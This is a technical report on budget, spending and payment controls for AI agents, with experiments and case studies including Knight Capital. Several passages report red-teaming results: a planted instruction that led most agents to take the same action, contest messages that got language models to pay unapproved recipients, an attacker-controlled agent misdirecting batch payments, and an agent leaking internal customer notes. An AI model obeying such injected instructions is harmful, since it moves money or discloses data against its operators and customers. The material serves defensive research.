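The four-line counter is not enough when several agents spend from the same allowance at once. Khan reproduced the problem with three agents and an allowance of 60 units, where a unit is a thousandth of a cent. Each agent had one model call to make. The software estimated the cost of each call at 31 units, and the true cost was 23.

| Moment | Without a lock | With a lock and a reservation |
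|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 asks | Recorded spending is 0 and 31 fits, so the call starts | The software sets aside 31, which leaves 29, and the call starts |
| Agent 2 asks | Recorded spending is still 0, so the call starts | 31 is more than 29, so the software refuses |
| Agent 3 asks | Recorded spending is still 0, so the call starts | The software refuses |
| The calls finish | The software records 3 × 23 = 69, which is 9 over | The software records 23 and returns 8, which leaves 37 |

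The program without a lock overspent in all 30 trials. While one agent waits for the model to reply, the others run and read an out-of-date total. The flaw is easy to miss when reading the code, because the program checks the allowance, makes the call and records the cost in that order.

Khan tested four more careful versions, and none of them overspent in 30 trials. Two of them, one written in Python and one in Rust, used a lock, which lets only one agent at a time read and change the total. Each locked version let one agent through and turned away the other two. The refusal need not be final, since the 37 units left over would cover a second call.

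The other two versions divided the allowance into equal parts before the agents started. With 60 units, each agent received 20, less than the 31 that a call had to reserve, so the software refused all three agents and they did no work. Khan then raised the allowance to 100. Each agent received 33, all three made their calls, and the total came to 69. Dividing an allowance is safe, but it requires a larger one than sharing does.

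The race is also easy to miss in testing. Khan tried several allowances, and the unlocked version overspent only when the allowance was too small to cover all three calls, so a developer who tests with a larger allowance won't see the fault.

Khan argues for using Rust because its compiler rejects the faulty program. Rust tracks which part of a program owns each piece of data, so two agents can't hold the same allowance by accident. The locked Python counter works just as well if programmers remember to use the lock everywhere the agent can spend. Khan's catalogue of bug reports and feature requests has eleven entries of roughly this kind, but the experiment is a minimal reconstruction and doesn't use code from any of them.

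The size of the overrun depends on how many actions can be in progress together. Suppose the shop's payment system checks each refund against the recorded total, pays it, and only then records it. Let *k* be the largest number of refunds in progress at any moment. When the system approves its last refund, the recorded total plus that refund is at most *B*. The recorded total leaves out only the other refunds in progress. There are at most *k* − 1 of those, each worth at most *c*. So the cumulative cap guarantees only that

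loss ≤ *B* + (*k* − 1)*c*

If the shop processes one refund at a time, the most it can lose is the ordinary cap of $30,000. With 50 refunds in progress, it could lose $42,250. If payments take a few seconds, the shop's burst allowance of 20 would keep *k*, the number of refunds in progress, at about 20 and the loss below $35,000. This assumes that the rate limiter takes its tokens in one step; if it has the same fault as the daily cap, it won't limit the loss.

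### Passing an allowance to a sub-agent

An agent with a large task often hands parts of it to other agents, called sub-agents. In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan (2026) apply a rule they call conservation, under which the allowances an agent hands out must add up to no more than its own. An agent with $30,000 can give two sub-agents $15,000 each, but not $20,000 each. If nobody knows how much work each part will take, Ye and Tan suggest equal shares. They also suggest keeping back 10–15% for unexpected costs and returning a finished sub-agent's unused allowance to a common pool.

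One experiment tested a rule that agents' allowances must not add up to more than a shared total. For each of 50 research topics, a coordinating program divided up to 100,000 tokens among three agents, which searched for material, analysed it and wrote a report. The allowances never exceeded the total, which was guaranteed because the program checks the sum before it hands out any tokens. This check does not ensure that agents keep to their allowances. In one run, an agent with 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the software halted it. Like LiteLLM, the software adds up usage only after each call.

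In another experiment, Ye and Tan report a 90% saving in tokens, but the token cap had little to do with it. Pairs of agents wrote and reviewed solutions to 70 programming problems, once under tight limits and once under looser ones. The capped pairs were allowed 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision, and their prompts included how much of each was left. The others had six rounds and no token limit. The capped pairs used 3,461 tokens on average, and the reported variance is too small for any of them to have come near 50,000. The saving must have come from the shorter revision or the prompts. The capped pairs solved 53% of the problems and the others solved 60%, a difference that could be due to chance.

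Khan later tested Ye and Tan's software alongside the Rust package and a locked Python counter, using a cap of $0.02. None of the three overspent. This result is more convincing than the developers' own tests because Khan had no stake in making a rival tool look good.

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proves a theorem about chains of delegation, in which one agent passes work to a second, the second to a third, and so on. Each resource, such as a file or an account, has a score between 0 and 1 for the damage that an agent could do with it. Each agent has a ceiling on its cumulative damage score, which a firm can derive from its existing risk documents, and the system records how much of this the agent has consumed. An agent can still reach a resource if the resource is within its scope and

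score ≤ ceiling − amount consumed

Under the theorem, called Blast Radius Monotonicity, an agent in the chain can't reach anything that the agent above it couldn't. Muruaga proves this by comparing the two agents term by term. The lower agent's scope is the overlap between the upper agent's scope and what its own role permits, so it can't be wider. Its ceiling can't be higher, and everything the upper agent has consumed counts against it from the start, so the difference between its ceiling and its consumption can't be larger.

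Programmers could easily forget to count what an agent has already spent against its sub-agent's limit. Suppose the shop's refund agent has paid out $20,000 of its $30,000 limit and hands the remaining orders to a sub-agent. The sub-agent can pay out only another $10,000 if it inherits the $20,000 count, but another $30,000 if the software starts its count at zero, even though its limit is no higher than the refund agent's.

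The theorem compares an agent only with the agents above it in its own chain. If the refund agent creates two sub-agents and each inherits the $20,000, each can pay out another $10,000. The theorem holds for both, but together they can bring the total to $40,000. Ye and Tan's rule prevents this because it requires the two new allowances to add up to at most $10,000. A shared count would also prevent it if the system updates the count in a single step before each action, as Muruaga requires.

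Muruaga tested the software on 99 scenarios with chains of two to eight handovers. It correctly allowed the actions in 23 scenarios and blocked them in 76, which shows that the code follows the model. In a separate set of 24 attacks, one got through. The system keeps its history of actions for only one session, so it doesn't detect a forbidden combination that an attacker spreads over several sessions. A shop that set its cumulative cap per conversation would have a similar gap, because a customer can open another chat.

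### Many agents, each within its own limit

Rules about handing down allowances don't help if separate departments each launch an agent with its own sensible limit. Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated such a fleet, with fifty purchasing agents that each handle one product line. Each agent may place orders of up to $50,000, subject to a rate limit, and the company is willing to risk a total loss of $250,000 in a trading day. A supplier's price alert makes buying look sensible to every agent, and for a twentieth of the day each is a hundred times as likely as usual to propose an order. The expected number of orders is about 125 during the alert and 24 in the rest of the day.

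A typical order is worth about $15,000, and the company recovers three quarters of an order's value on average. Mohammadi therefore counts only the part of an order that the company might not get back. The system counts 52% of each order's value, a cautious figure that the loss should exceed in only one order in twenty.

The system keeps a running total of these charges for each agent, each workflow (a group of agents on one job) and the whole company. Before an order goes out, the system refuses it if the charge would push any of the three totals over its limit. Otherwise it adds the charge to all three totals in one indivisible step, so two agents can't both use the same remaining part of the company's limit.

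Mohammadi ran the simulation 300 times with each arrangement and then varied the number of agents. Mohammadi gives the average results as multiples of the $250,000 limit, and this report converts them to dollars below.

| Agents | Loss with individual limits only | Loss with the shared account |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | within the limit | about $120,000 |
| 50 | $600,000 | about $120,000 |
| 200 | $2.4 million | about $120,000 |
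| 1,000 | $12 million | about $120,000 |

The individual checks approved every order, but with 50 agents the fleet exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs. The shared account kept every run within the limit. With the account, losses stop at around half the limit because each dollar ordered adds 52 cents to the account's total, while the real loss averages about 25 cents.

The largest loss is 48 times the limit, partly because Mohammadi held the limit at $250,000 while the fleet grew from 50 agents to 1,000. With 20 times as many agents, the loss was 20 times as large. A real company with 1,000 purchasing agents would presumably accept a larger loss, so the ratio probably makes the result look worse than it is. But the loss still grows with the fleet unless somebody lowers the individual limits each time agents are added.

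The simulation assumes that agents react together. For evidence, Mohammadi analysed 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks. In one benchmark, agents working on different tasks encountered the same planted instruction, and on average 84% of them took the same outside action. This is good evidence that an attack can make many agents act the same way at once, but weaker evidence that price alerts can, because alerts don't tell agents what to do.

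Dividing the $250,000 equally among the 50 agents would satisfy Ye and Tan's rule, but each agent would have only $5,000. The charge on a typical order is $7,800, so most agents couldn't place even one. With a shared account, the individual limits can safely add up to more than the total, because the system checks the total as well. In one variant, Mohammadi limited each agent to 5% of the company's allowance. Forty agents working together for an attacker then had combined limits of twice the allowance, but they still couldn't exceed it.

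A shared account also limits how much an attacker can move by splitting one large transfer into many small ones. When the attacker tried to move $1.5 million this way, the individual checks let all of it through, while the shared account let through $459,000, however small the pieces were.

The company could instead install a circuit breaker, which halts the whole fleet once measured losses reach the limit. In the simulation, the final loss was 1.03 times the limit when the system measured losses instantly. When losses took as long to appear as the alert lasted, the final loss was 2.2 times the limit, only slightly less than the 2.4 times with individual checks alone.

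The shared account blocks good orders along with bad ones. It allowed all the routine orders before the alert but only 14% of those that the alert prompted. Once the account was full, agents with ordinary needs had to wait until the next day. Giving a malfunctioning workflow its own smaller account raised the share of orders that a properly functioning workflow could complete from 48% to 89%. Mohammadi also tried letting a person approve a limited number of exceptions, which the system recorded separately. This restored 93% of the later traffic and added $75,000 of approved risk.

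The account can also be wrong about how much the company stands to lose. When Mohammadi halved the charges, 32% of runs exceeded the limit. When the alert also made orders harder to reverse, so that the company recovered only a quarter of their value, 59% of runs exceeded it, although the account showed no overrun. If the charges are too high instead, the system blocks useful orders, and somebody soon complains. The shop avoids the pricing problem by counting every refund at its full value. This is too cautious for store credit that the shop could still cancel, but it can't understate a loss.

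### What reserving costs

The main drawback of reserving money for model calls is that the money sits idle. Khan calculates that, with the default estimates, a business running 1,000 sessions a day at $0.50 each would tie up about $3,000 to cover $500 of spending. This matters only if the business pays its provider in advance. Having the provider count the tokens brings the reservation close to the true cost, but it delays each call by one to two seconds.

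A cautious cost estimate also stops an agent before it has spent its allowance. Khan added the package to an existing agent framework called Rig and gave an agent 40 tasks and $0.05. The agent completed 22 tasks for $0.0404, and the software blocked the other 18. Nearly a fifth of the money was left, but the software estimated each task at more than five times its actual cost, which exceeded the remaining balance. When four agents shared $0.05, they completed 11, 4, 6 and 2 calls, because the account funded requests in the order they arrived. A business that needs every agent to complete some work has to reserve a minimum amount for each.

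The estimates fail for reasoning models, which work through a problem in long hidden text before they answer. Providers charge for this text, and the usual cap on answer length doesn't limit it. Khan puts it at 5 to 50 times the length of the visible answer. Many current models do this, so it is a serious problem for computing bills. Khan advises using the provider's limit on reasoning as the main control and reservation as a second layer.

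### From model calls to payments

None of these experiments sent real money through a payment system. Khan's agents spent cents or fractions of a cent on model calls, mostly in retry loops, and Mohammadi simulated the purchases.

The race between agents should also occur with payments, because it depends only on when a program reads and updates a total, not on whether the total counts tokens or dollars. Slow payments make the race more likely, since more requests can arrive before the system records the first one.

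The problem with estimates mostly doesn't apply to refunds, since the shop knows the amount in advance. Some payments change after approval, such as a hotel bill that later includes the minibar or an invoice in a foreign currency. For those, the business has to reserve a margin and accept that some of it will go unused.

The payment system's records can also differ from the bank's, for example because of fees or a payment that went through twice. Khan simulated a comparable problem, in which a model provider reports less usage than it charges for. When the provider reported half of the usage, two thirds of 1,000 sessions went over the cap, and the average overrun was 14%. When it reported a fifth, every session went over, by an average of 138%. The software couldn't detect this because it received only the reported figures. In a similar simulation, comparing the records with the true bill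 after every three calls reduced the average overrun to 23%. A payment system is unlikely to be wrong by a factor of five, but the shop should still compare its running total with the bank's figures more than once a month.

Khan's allowance exists inside one running program. If the shop's payment system runs on several servers, a lock inside one of them doesn't stop the others, so the total has to be kept in a database that they all use. This is unlikely to be too slow. Mohammadi measured 2.6 microseconds to reserve and confirm a charge in the memory of a single computer, with nothing to preserve the account in a crash. Even a much slower database could keep up with 60 refunds an hour.

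The shop also has to decide what a server should do when it can't reach the shared total. If the server stops paying refunds, customers wait until the connection returns. If it keeps paying and reports the refunds later, a fault during the outage can push the total past the daily cap. Mohammadi thinks a budget that can be exceeded in this way can't enforce safety. Stopping is the better choice for refunds, because a short delay does little harm.

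The shop can test its own system for the race condition in an afternoon. In a test copy of the payment system, it sets the daily cap to $100, sends 20 refund requests of $80 at the same moment, and repeats this with the requests spread across all the servers. Exactly one refund should go through each time. The cap must be small because a larger one might cover all 20 requests, and then even a faulty system would pass.

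## Studies of errors that stay within the limits

Suppose the shop's refund agent overpays every customer by $5, perhaps because it doesn't deduct a 10% restocking fee on a $50 item. With 400 refunds a day, the shop loses $2,000 a day. Over 30 days it loses $60,000, twice what the fast fault could cost it in a day. The limits work as designed but don't stop the loss. No refund comes near the $250 cap, the daily total rises from $18,000 to $20,000, well below the $30,000 cap, and the number of refunds an hour doesn't change.

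The loss bound still holds, but it is too high to be useful here, because it allows a loss of $900,000 from a fault that nobody notices for 30 days.

Lowering the daily cap hardly helps. At $19,000, the agent would make 380 refunds instead of 400 and overpay on each, so the shop would still lose $1,900 a day, and 20 customers would have to wait. The lower cap is useful only if somebody asks why the agent keeps reaching it, but an agent that refunds the correct amounts would also reach it on a busy day.

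Ordinary errors can stay within the limits. *trajectory-judge* (2026), a study of how well language models assess agents' work, uses a test refund tool that accepts any positive amount up to the order total. In some of its scenarios, the customer owes a restocking fee of 5, 10 or 15%, but the tool would still pay the full price. *MemEvoBench* (2026) lists the risk that an agent with a memory of past cases treats a few small refunds as a general rule for saving money, even where the rule invites abuse. The list describes possible failures and does not measure how often they occur.

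### What checks on single payments miss

Two surveys from 2026 argue that payment controls cover too little at a time. Both titles begin with "SoK", for "systematization of knowledge", which security researchers use to label surveys of a field. *SoK* by Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) reviews systems in which agents pay each other over a blockchain. It argues that a series of individually valid payments can exceed what the owner meant to allow, through repetition, fragmentation or timing.

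The $5 overpayment is a case of repetition. Fragmentation would mean splitting a $600 refund for a sofa into three refunds of $200 so that none goes to a member of staff. Timing includes exploiting the midnight reset of a daily cap. Several agents can also divide the payments so that each stays within its own rules, the problem Mohammadi's fleet-wide account addresses.

In *SoK*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) cover the security of agents in commerce more broadly and conclude that the most damaging campaigns are "often cumulative rather than spectacular". One of their examples is structuring, a practice much older than AI. American money services businesses must report cash transactions above $10,000, so people who want to avoid a report make several smaller ones.

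Neither survey measured how often agents cause losses this way. Mao and colleagues base their conclusion partly on scenarios they constructed. Zhang and colleagues overstate their case when they write that payment rules don't capture cumulative spending, because their own classification includes a class of rules with rate limits and cumulative spending bounds. Their criticism applies to a system that checks only single payments, but the shop has a daily cap and an hourly limit.

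Another of their objections does apply to the shop. An owner typically gives an agent standing permission to pay, and nobody checks whether the later payments still serve the original purpose.

### Rules over the whole sequence

The obvious response to the surveys is to total payments in more than one way. *AESP* (2026), a design for agents' payments, combines a per-transaction cap with rolling daily, weekly and monthly totals that include outstanding reservations. The shop could also apply its $250 cap to the total refunded on each order, so that the second $200 refund for the sofa would go to staff.

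A cap over a longer period can be tighter, because random ups and downs partly cancel out. The shop ordinarily refunds $126,000 a week. With a weekly cap of $135,000, the overpaying agent would hit the cap on the seventh day, after overpaying $13,500. That is much less than $60,000, but the cap is only 7% above ordinary refunds, and honest refunds could easily rise by more than that in the week after Christmas.

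In *AESP*, an agent may hold several policies at once, and the system approves a payment if any one of them permits it. A payment that fails an agent's everyday policy can therefore pass under a more generous emergency policy. Adding a strict policy doesn't block any payments that a looser one still permits.

Totals cover only amounts and counts. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose rules that take into account everything the agent has done so far in a task, which they call its path. Each rule is a function

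π(*A*, *P*, *s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

where *A* is the agent's identity, *P* the path so far, *s* the action it proposes next, and Σ a record shared by all the company's agents. The result is the probability that the action would break the rule. A database query may be harmless, and so may an email to someone outside the company, but an email that follows a query could carry the data out. A rule can return 1 for the email if no human approval appears earlier in the path, and 0 if one does. An ordinary list of permissions is the special case in which the rule ignores the path. For the shop, a useful rule would block a refund unless the warehouse has already scanned the returned item.

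*Securing Agentic AI* (2026) also argues for judging whole sequences, but notes that most agent benchmarks include no concrete policy against which to test such rules.

Kaptein and colleagues present a framework and no experiments, and some of them work for Kyvvu, a company that is developing a product of this kind. They admit that the product's scores are ratings of severity, because nobody yet has the data to turn them into real probabilities. This matters when the system combines several rules. It calculates the chance that an action breaks at least one rule as

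*v* = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)(1 − π₃)…

Ten rules that each return 0.1 combine to a score of 0.65, which might block an action that no single rule would have stopped. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend running new rules for a while in a mode that only records what they would have done.

Rules about paths don't catch the $5 overpayment either. The agent looks up the order, confirms the warehouse scan and pays the customer in the right sequence, but the amount is wrong. To catch gradual changes that stay within tolerance at each step, Kaptein and colleagues suggest comparing an agent's behavior over many runs with a baseline.

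For the shop, the natural baseline is the average refund. If refunds have a standard deviation of $40, the average of one day's 400 refunds has a standard error of $2. A rise from $45 to $50 is then 2.5 standard errors after one day and 3.5 after two, by which time an alarm set at three has probably gone off and the shop has lost about $4,000. This assumes that the shop keeps selling the same mix of goods. If it adds a more expensive line, the average will rise even if the agent makes no errors, so the alarm should prompt someone to look rather than stop the agent automatically.

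### Counting changes to a batch of payments

Even when the action is a payment, money can be the wrong thing to add up. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that pays a batch of bills after its owner has gone home. In one example, the batch has four payouts of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. The owner has approved an original recipient and one alternative for each payout, and has allowed at most one switch to an alternative. The company then decides to switch the recipient of the 12-unit payout. The payments fall due before the payment system can verify this decision, and an attacker controls the agent.

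Each payment the attacker can make has an approved recipient, the exact approved amount and a valid signature. The question is how much money the attacker can still send to the wrong people.

If the company caps the total value of switched payments, the cap must be at least 12 units so that the agent can switch the largest payout when the company wants it to. But 12 units also cover all three small payouts. The attacker can therefore pay the large payout to the old recipient and switch the three small ones, sending all 24 units to the wrong recipients. If the company instead limits the *number* of switches to one, the attacker can misdirect only the large payout and one small one, or 16 units.

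No control with the same information can do better than 16, because one plan the owner approved leaves the large payout alone and switches one small one. A payment system that can't determine which plan is current has to let that through.

The general result has the same shape. Let *q* be the number of switches allowed and *H* the sum of the *q* largest payments. When a switch changes the recipient but not the amount, the most that can go astray is

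- *H* + *K* with a cap on value, where *K* is the largest total of the remaining payments that fits within *H*;
- *H* + *S* with a cap on number, where *S* is the sum of the *q* largest remaining payments (or all of them, if fewer than *q* remain).

*S* is never larger than *K*, so counting is never worse. It is better when many small payments fit under a cap that has to allow a large one.

The theorem makes strong assumptions: one trusted system checks and records every payment in a single step, the batch starts with an unused allowance, and the attacker can pass off any approved plan as the current one. Its result includes misdirected money that the company later recovers.

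Zheng and colleagues calculated the worst case for batches built from 356,613 simulated transaction amounts. In batches of 16 to 64 payments, with a quarter of the payments open to switching, the count limit reduced the worst-case misdirected total by 16 to 17% compared with the tightest cap on value. For a second set of amounts, the reduction was 10 to 13%. With only one switch allowed in a batch of 64, the reduction for the simulated amounts fell to 1.3%, and there was none when the company allowed switches for half the batch or when all the payments were equal. The researchers say they widened the range of settings after their early gains turned out small, so the larger percentages deserve some caution. They also ran one batch of eight payments through MetaMask's software for delegated payments, using test money. All 37 approved plans went through under both limits, and the worst misdirected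 total fell from 93,962 to 81,056 units.

The best possible limit still leaves two thirds of the example batch exposed, and for a business the 16 units that are misdirected matter more than the percentages. In the model, the misdirected amount falls to zero if the payment system can verify the current plan before it pays. A company should therefore hold any payment that can wait for that check. For the rest, it can limit how many recipients may change. The mandates of the Agent Payments Protocol, a scheme for authorising agents' purchases, can already include a maximum number of payments.

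### Lists of permitted recipients

A stricter way to prevent payments to the wrong recipient is to allow only recipients on a fixed list. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) tested several combinations of caps and lists. In a public contest with a prize pool of $6,500, people wrote 4,371 messages intended to make an agent at a simulated bank send money where it shouldn't. Uchibeke replayed the messages against 14 language models. In half of the planned trials, the model's payment requests went through unchecked, while in the rest a program outside the model first checked each request against the rules.

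The contest had five levels. The table gives the rules at each level and the program's decisions on the payment requests it received.

| Level | Most per payment | Permitted recipients | Requests allowed | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50,000 | Anyone | 1,912 | 16 |
| 2 | $2,500 | Three | 577 | 106 |
| 3 | $500, plus a daily cap | One | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | $1,000, plus other caps and an audit code | One | 24,872 | 79 |
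| 5 | No payments | None | 0 | 9,385 |

At levels 2 to 4, models without the outside check paid someone who wasn't on the list in 140 of 76,842 trials. With the check, this happened in none of 69,297 trials, although 25,370 of them included a successful payment. At level 5, models without the check made payments in 5,362 of 22,320 trials, while models with it made no payments in 20,109 trials. This is expected, because the check may not approve any payment at that level.

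The finding of zero failures at levels 2 to 4 is less certain than it would be if all 69,297 trials were independent, since many reused messages from the same contest session. Uchibeke therefore counts the 790 sessions instead. When *n* independent attempts produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, so the upper bound here is about 0.38% per session. The 140 failures also came from only 24 sessions, and nearly half of them came from one.

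Uchibeke founded the company that develops the check, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses. But the outcome measure is simple, and others can recount it from the released data. A more serious gap is that every message came from an attacker, so the trials can't measure how often the check would refuse an honest customer.

Of the 187 requests that the program refused at levels 2 to 4, 148 named a recipient forbidden by the list and only 13 exceeded a limit. An attacker who wants money sent to a particular account has little reason to ask for an amount above the cap.

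But a list of approved recipients can't establish why a payment is due. At level 4, with no outside check, 809 of 1,293 messages led all 14 models to pay, always to the approved recipient. Uchibeke doesn't count these payments as failures, because the rules permit them, but warns that a permitted payment doesn't prove that the request was legitimate. For example, an approved supplier can still send an invoice for goods that never arrived.

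A list must also be narrow enough for the action. The wrong credit card in *LedgerAgent* was a valid one on the customer's own profile, so it passed a general check, and only a comparison with the order's payment record caught it. For refunds, the permitted list should contain only the payment methods used for the order and any alternative the shop's policy allows. Suppliers change more often, so a company could have a person review the first payment to each new one. *AESP* has a similar option for an agent's first payment under a policy.

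### Reconciliation and sampling

A business has to compare each payment with a separate record of what it owed, a process called reconciliation, to catch a wrong purpose or a slightly wrong amount. Zhang and colleagues explain that agents' payment systems don't do this by default because they treat a transfer as complete once the money arrives, whether or not the seller delivered anything, and the evidence of delivery is in a different log.

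The shop can compare each day's refunds with the items the warehouse received, the prices the customers paid and any restocking fees. The $5 error would show up on the first evening, after a loss of $2,000. Because the rule is simple, the payment system could even calculate the correct amount itself before it pays. The agent must not be able to edit the warehouse's record, or one error could corrupt both sides of the comparison.

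Reconciliation has to happen soon enough to prevent losses. Zheng and colleagues cite an audit of the City University of New York, in which late reconciliation led to a duplicate payment of $544. Somebody cashed the original check before the university stopped it, and the university never got the money back. Both payments were small enough to pass any sensible cap. The identifiers that stop a retried refund from going out twice can prevent the simplest duplicates, and they worked in all ten attempts in a small test in *APEX*. A replacement check usually has a new number, so the identifier has to refer to the debt rather than the check.

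Some refunds have no second record. For example, if a shop refunds customers for a damaged lamp based on a photo and lets them keep it, the warehouse has nothing to scan. A person can instead review a random sample of completed refunds. Kaptein and colleagues note that a review after the fact can detect violations but can't prevent them. It can still shorten the time it takes to stop the errors from months to days.

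Suppose an employee checks 20 of the 400 refunds each day. If the agent overpays everyone, the first check will catch it. If the agent gets only 1% of refunds wrong, the chance of finding at least one error on a given day is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, and finding the first one takes five or six days on average. The rule Uchibeke uses for zero failures also applies here. After 15 days, or 300 checks, with no errors, the shop can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1%.

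Whether that is good enough depends on the size of the errors. If four refunds a day are each $5 too high, the shop loses $20, which is less than the reviewer's time costs. If they are each $200 too high, it loses $800 a day, or about $4,400 before the first discovery, and all of them could be under the $250 cap. The shop should therefore sample large refunds more heavily than small ones. The reviewer also needs the original photo and order, because the agent's summary may repeat its mistake.

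### Harm that has no price

Some of the most serious errors a refund agent can make involve no immediate payment, so a dollar cap does not catch them. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) includes a test in which a customer asks for a refund on a headset. The agent correctly works out that a supervisor should decide and that it should not tell the customer why. It then sends the customer a reply that mentions internal notes about their past refund behavior.

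When harm grows with volume, a limit can use counts instead of dollars. The shop's agent normally needs one customer's record per conversation, so the shop might allow it three records per conversation and 600 a day. The limit must apply to records, not queries, because a single query can return the entire customer table. Similarly, a limit on email should count recipients, because one message can go to a mailing list of thousands. The shop could also require a person's approval for deleting more than a few records.

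Kaptein and colleagues include a simpler count among their example rules, a score that rises with the number of steps in a task and reaches 1 at a set maximum. This stops an agent that would otherwise continue indefinitely. But an agent that can write programs may put thousands of actions into one script, and the rule will undercount them if the system records the script as one step. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. It is better to count actions at the database or mail server.

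A count gives every record the same weight, though one leaked medical file may do more harm than a thousand leaked delivery addresses. The company could weight each kind of record differently, as Muruaga does with damage scores, or keep a running total of estimated harm. *CASEL* (2026) describes such a total. Before each action, the system estimates the expected harm, which is the probability of failure multiplied by the harm it would cause. If the estimate would push the total over a budget, the system doesn't let the agent act directly. If no estimate is below the true expected harm, the expected harm of the whole task stays within the budget.

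That condition is hard to meet. *CASEL* points out that the guarantee needs an upper bound at every step, so estimates that are right on average aren't enough. Even when the condition is met, the budget limits only the average damage over many tasks, and a single task can do far more. The total also leaves out actions that the system handles another way, such as by sending them to a person for review, and those can go wrong too.

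When even one disclosure is unacceptable, the limit should be zero. The agent in the headset case needed to know that a supervisor must decide, but it didn't need the notes explaining why. If the customer database returns only "refer to supervisor", the agent can't leak the notes. A lost record is easier to deal with than a leaked one if the shop has a backup that the agent can't delete.

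## Two trading failures: Knight Capital and Citigroup

Stock trading provides the best-documented cases of machines repeating an error at high speed. Trading firms have long let software send orders without a person approving each one. Exchanges record when every order arrives, and regulators can demand a firm's internal records and publish what they find. Regulators' accounts of Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022 show which limits existed on the day, how high they were and what each one did.

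Neither case involved an AI agent. At Knight, conventional software ran an old piece of code. At Citigroup, a trader typed a number into the wrong box, and an algorithm carried out the order as designed. The cases are still good evidence about limits, because a cap on dollars works the same way whether a language model, a faulty program or a person produces the order. They are not evidence of how often agents make mistakes.

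### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a New Jersey broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. The fullest account of its failure is *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which contains the findings of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

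The fault was in a router, a program that took a customer's order and sent smaller orders to the exchanges until it had bought or sold enough shares. An old feature of the router, called Power Peg, counted the shares traded so far and stopped when the customer's order was complete, so each order had, in effect, its own cumulative cap. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting function to an earlier point in the program and didn't test Power Peg again. Power Peg's cap no longer worked, but nobody noticed because the feature wasn't in use.

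In late July 2012, Knight installed new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. The router ran on eight servers, and a technician forgot to copy the new code to one of them. Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check the work. When the program began on 1 August, the setting started the new feature on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

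Another part of Knight's system detected when the customers' orders were complete, but it didn't pass this information to the router, which kept trading. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

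From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

Staff looked for the cause of the trading while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, so those servers began to run Power Peg as well. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. How soon the trading stopped therefore depended on how quickly staff could diagnose the fault, even though they could have switched the router off without a diagnosis.

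### A limit connected to nothing

A per-transaction cap wouldn't have helped Knight, because the average trade was only about 100 shares. Knight also had a control on the price of orders, but it didn't cover the 212 orders, which had arrived before the market opened. Knight needed a limit on the total, and it already had one on the 33 Account, the internal account where the unwanted trades collected. The account's gross position (the value of shares bought plus the value of shares sold short) was limited to $2 million, but Knight's unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion, more than 3,300 times that limit.

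The router kept sending orders because Knight had never connected the limit to it. Staff instead watched a monitoring screen that showed positions only after the trades had happened. The screen sent no alerts and didn't display the limits, so staff had to know them already. When trading was heavy, it also lagged and showed wrong figures. Senior staff saw a large position building up in the 33 Account when the market opened, but the account held positions from several sources, and they couldn't quickly tell where this one came from.

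Elsewhere at Knight, one trading group already had strategies that shut down automatically when their losses exceeded a limit. Some other groups had position limits, but these, unlike limits that use reservation, didn't count orders that Knight had sent and the market hadn't yet filled.

The SEC didn't estimate what an automatic stop at $2 million would have saved, but its figures allow a rough estimate. Knight built up $6.65 billion of positions in 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that pace, the router would have reached the limit in the first second. The pace was probably slower before staff removed the good code from the other servers, but even at a tenth of the average, the router would have reached the limit in about eight seconds. Some orders would already have been on their way to the exchanges, but even if the stop had taken ten seconds to work at the average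 pace, Knight would have held only about $25 million of unwanted positions. It actually lost about 7% of the value of its positions, which on $25 million would be less than $2 million. The percentage would probably have been lower too, since Knight's own trading moved prices. In 37 stocks, it made up more than half of the trading volume while the price moved by over 10%.

Connecting the limit to the router mattered far more than choosing the right number. Knight might not have tolerated a hard stop at $2 million, because the router handled at least 1% of all trading in listed American shares and stopping it would have held up many customers' orders. An account that collects positions from several sources might also exceed $2 million on an ordinary busy day. But even a limit a hundred times higher, at $200 million, would have stopped the router after about 80 seconds at its average pace if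 the two had been connected. A 7% loss on $200 million is $14 million.

Knight could also have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, a control that the SEC mentions. This check needs no dollar limit. If a customer orders 1,000 shares, the router should never buy more than 1,000. Power Peg kept the same count until 2005, but here a separate program would keep it, so a change to the router couldn't disable it. Similarly, the shop could refuse any refund that would bring the total refunds on an order above what the customer paid.

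Knight had an earlier chance to find these gaps. In October 2011 one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote prices to the market, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved but didn't ask whether its other systems could also send wrong orders. Its compliance staff also reviewed the firm's controls that year, but they mostly listed the existing ones and confirmed that each worked as intended, so they couldn't have found a missing control this way. When the SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, one of its officials said that brokers must ask what would happen if each component malfunctioned and what would limit the harm.

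### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Citigroup had many more limits than Knight, and several of them worked, but it still sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake. Two British regulators investigated: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how firms behave in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises their safety and soundness. Each published its findings in a *Final Notice* (2024).

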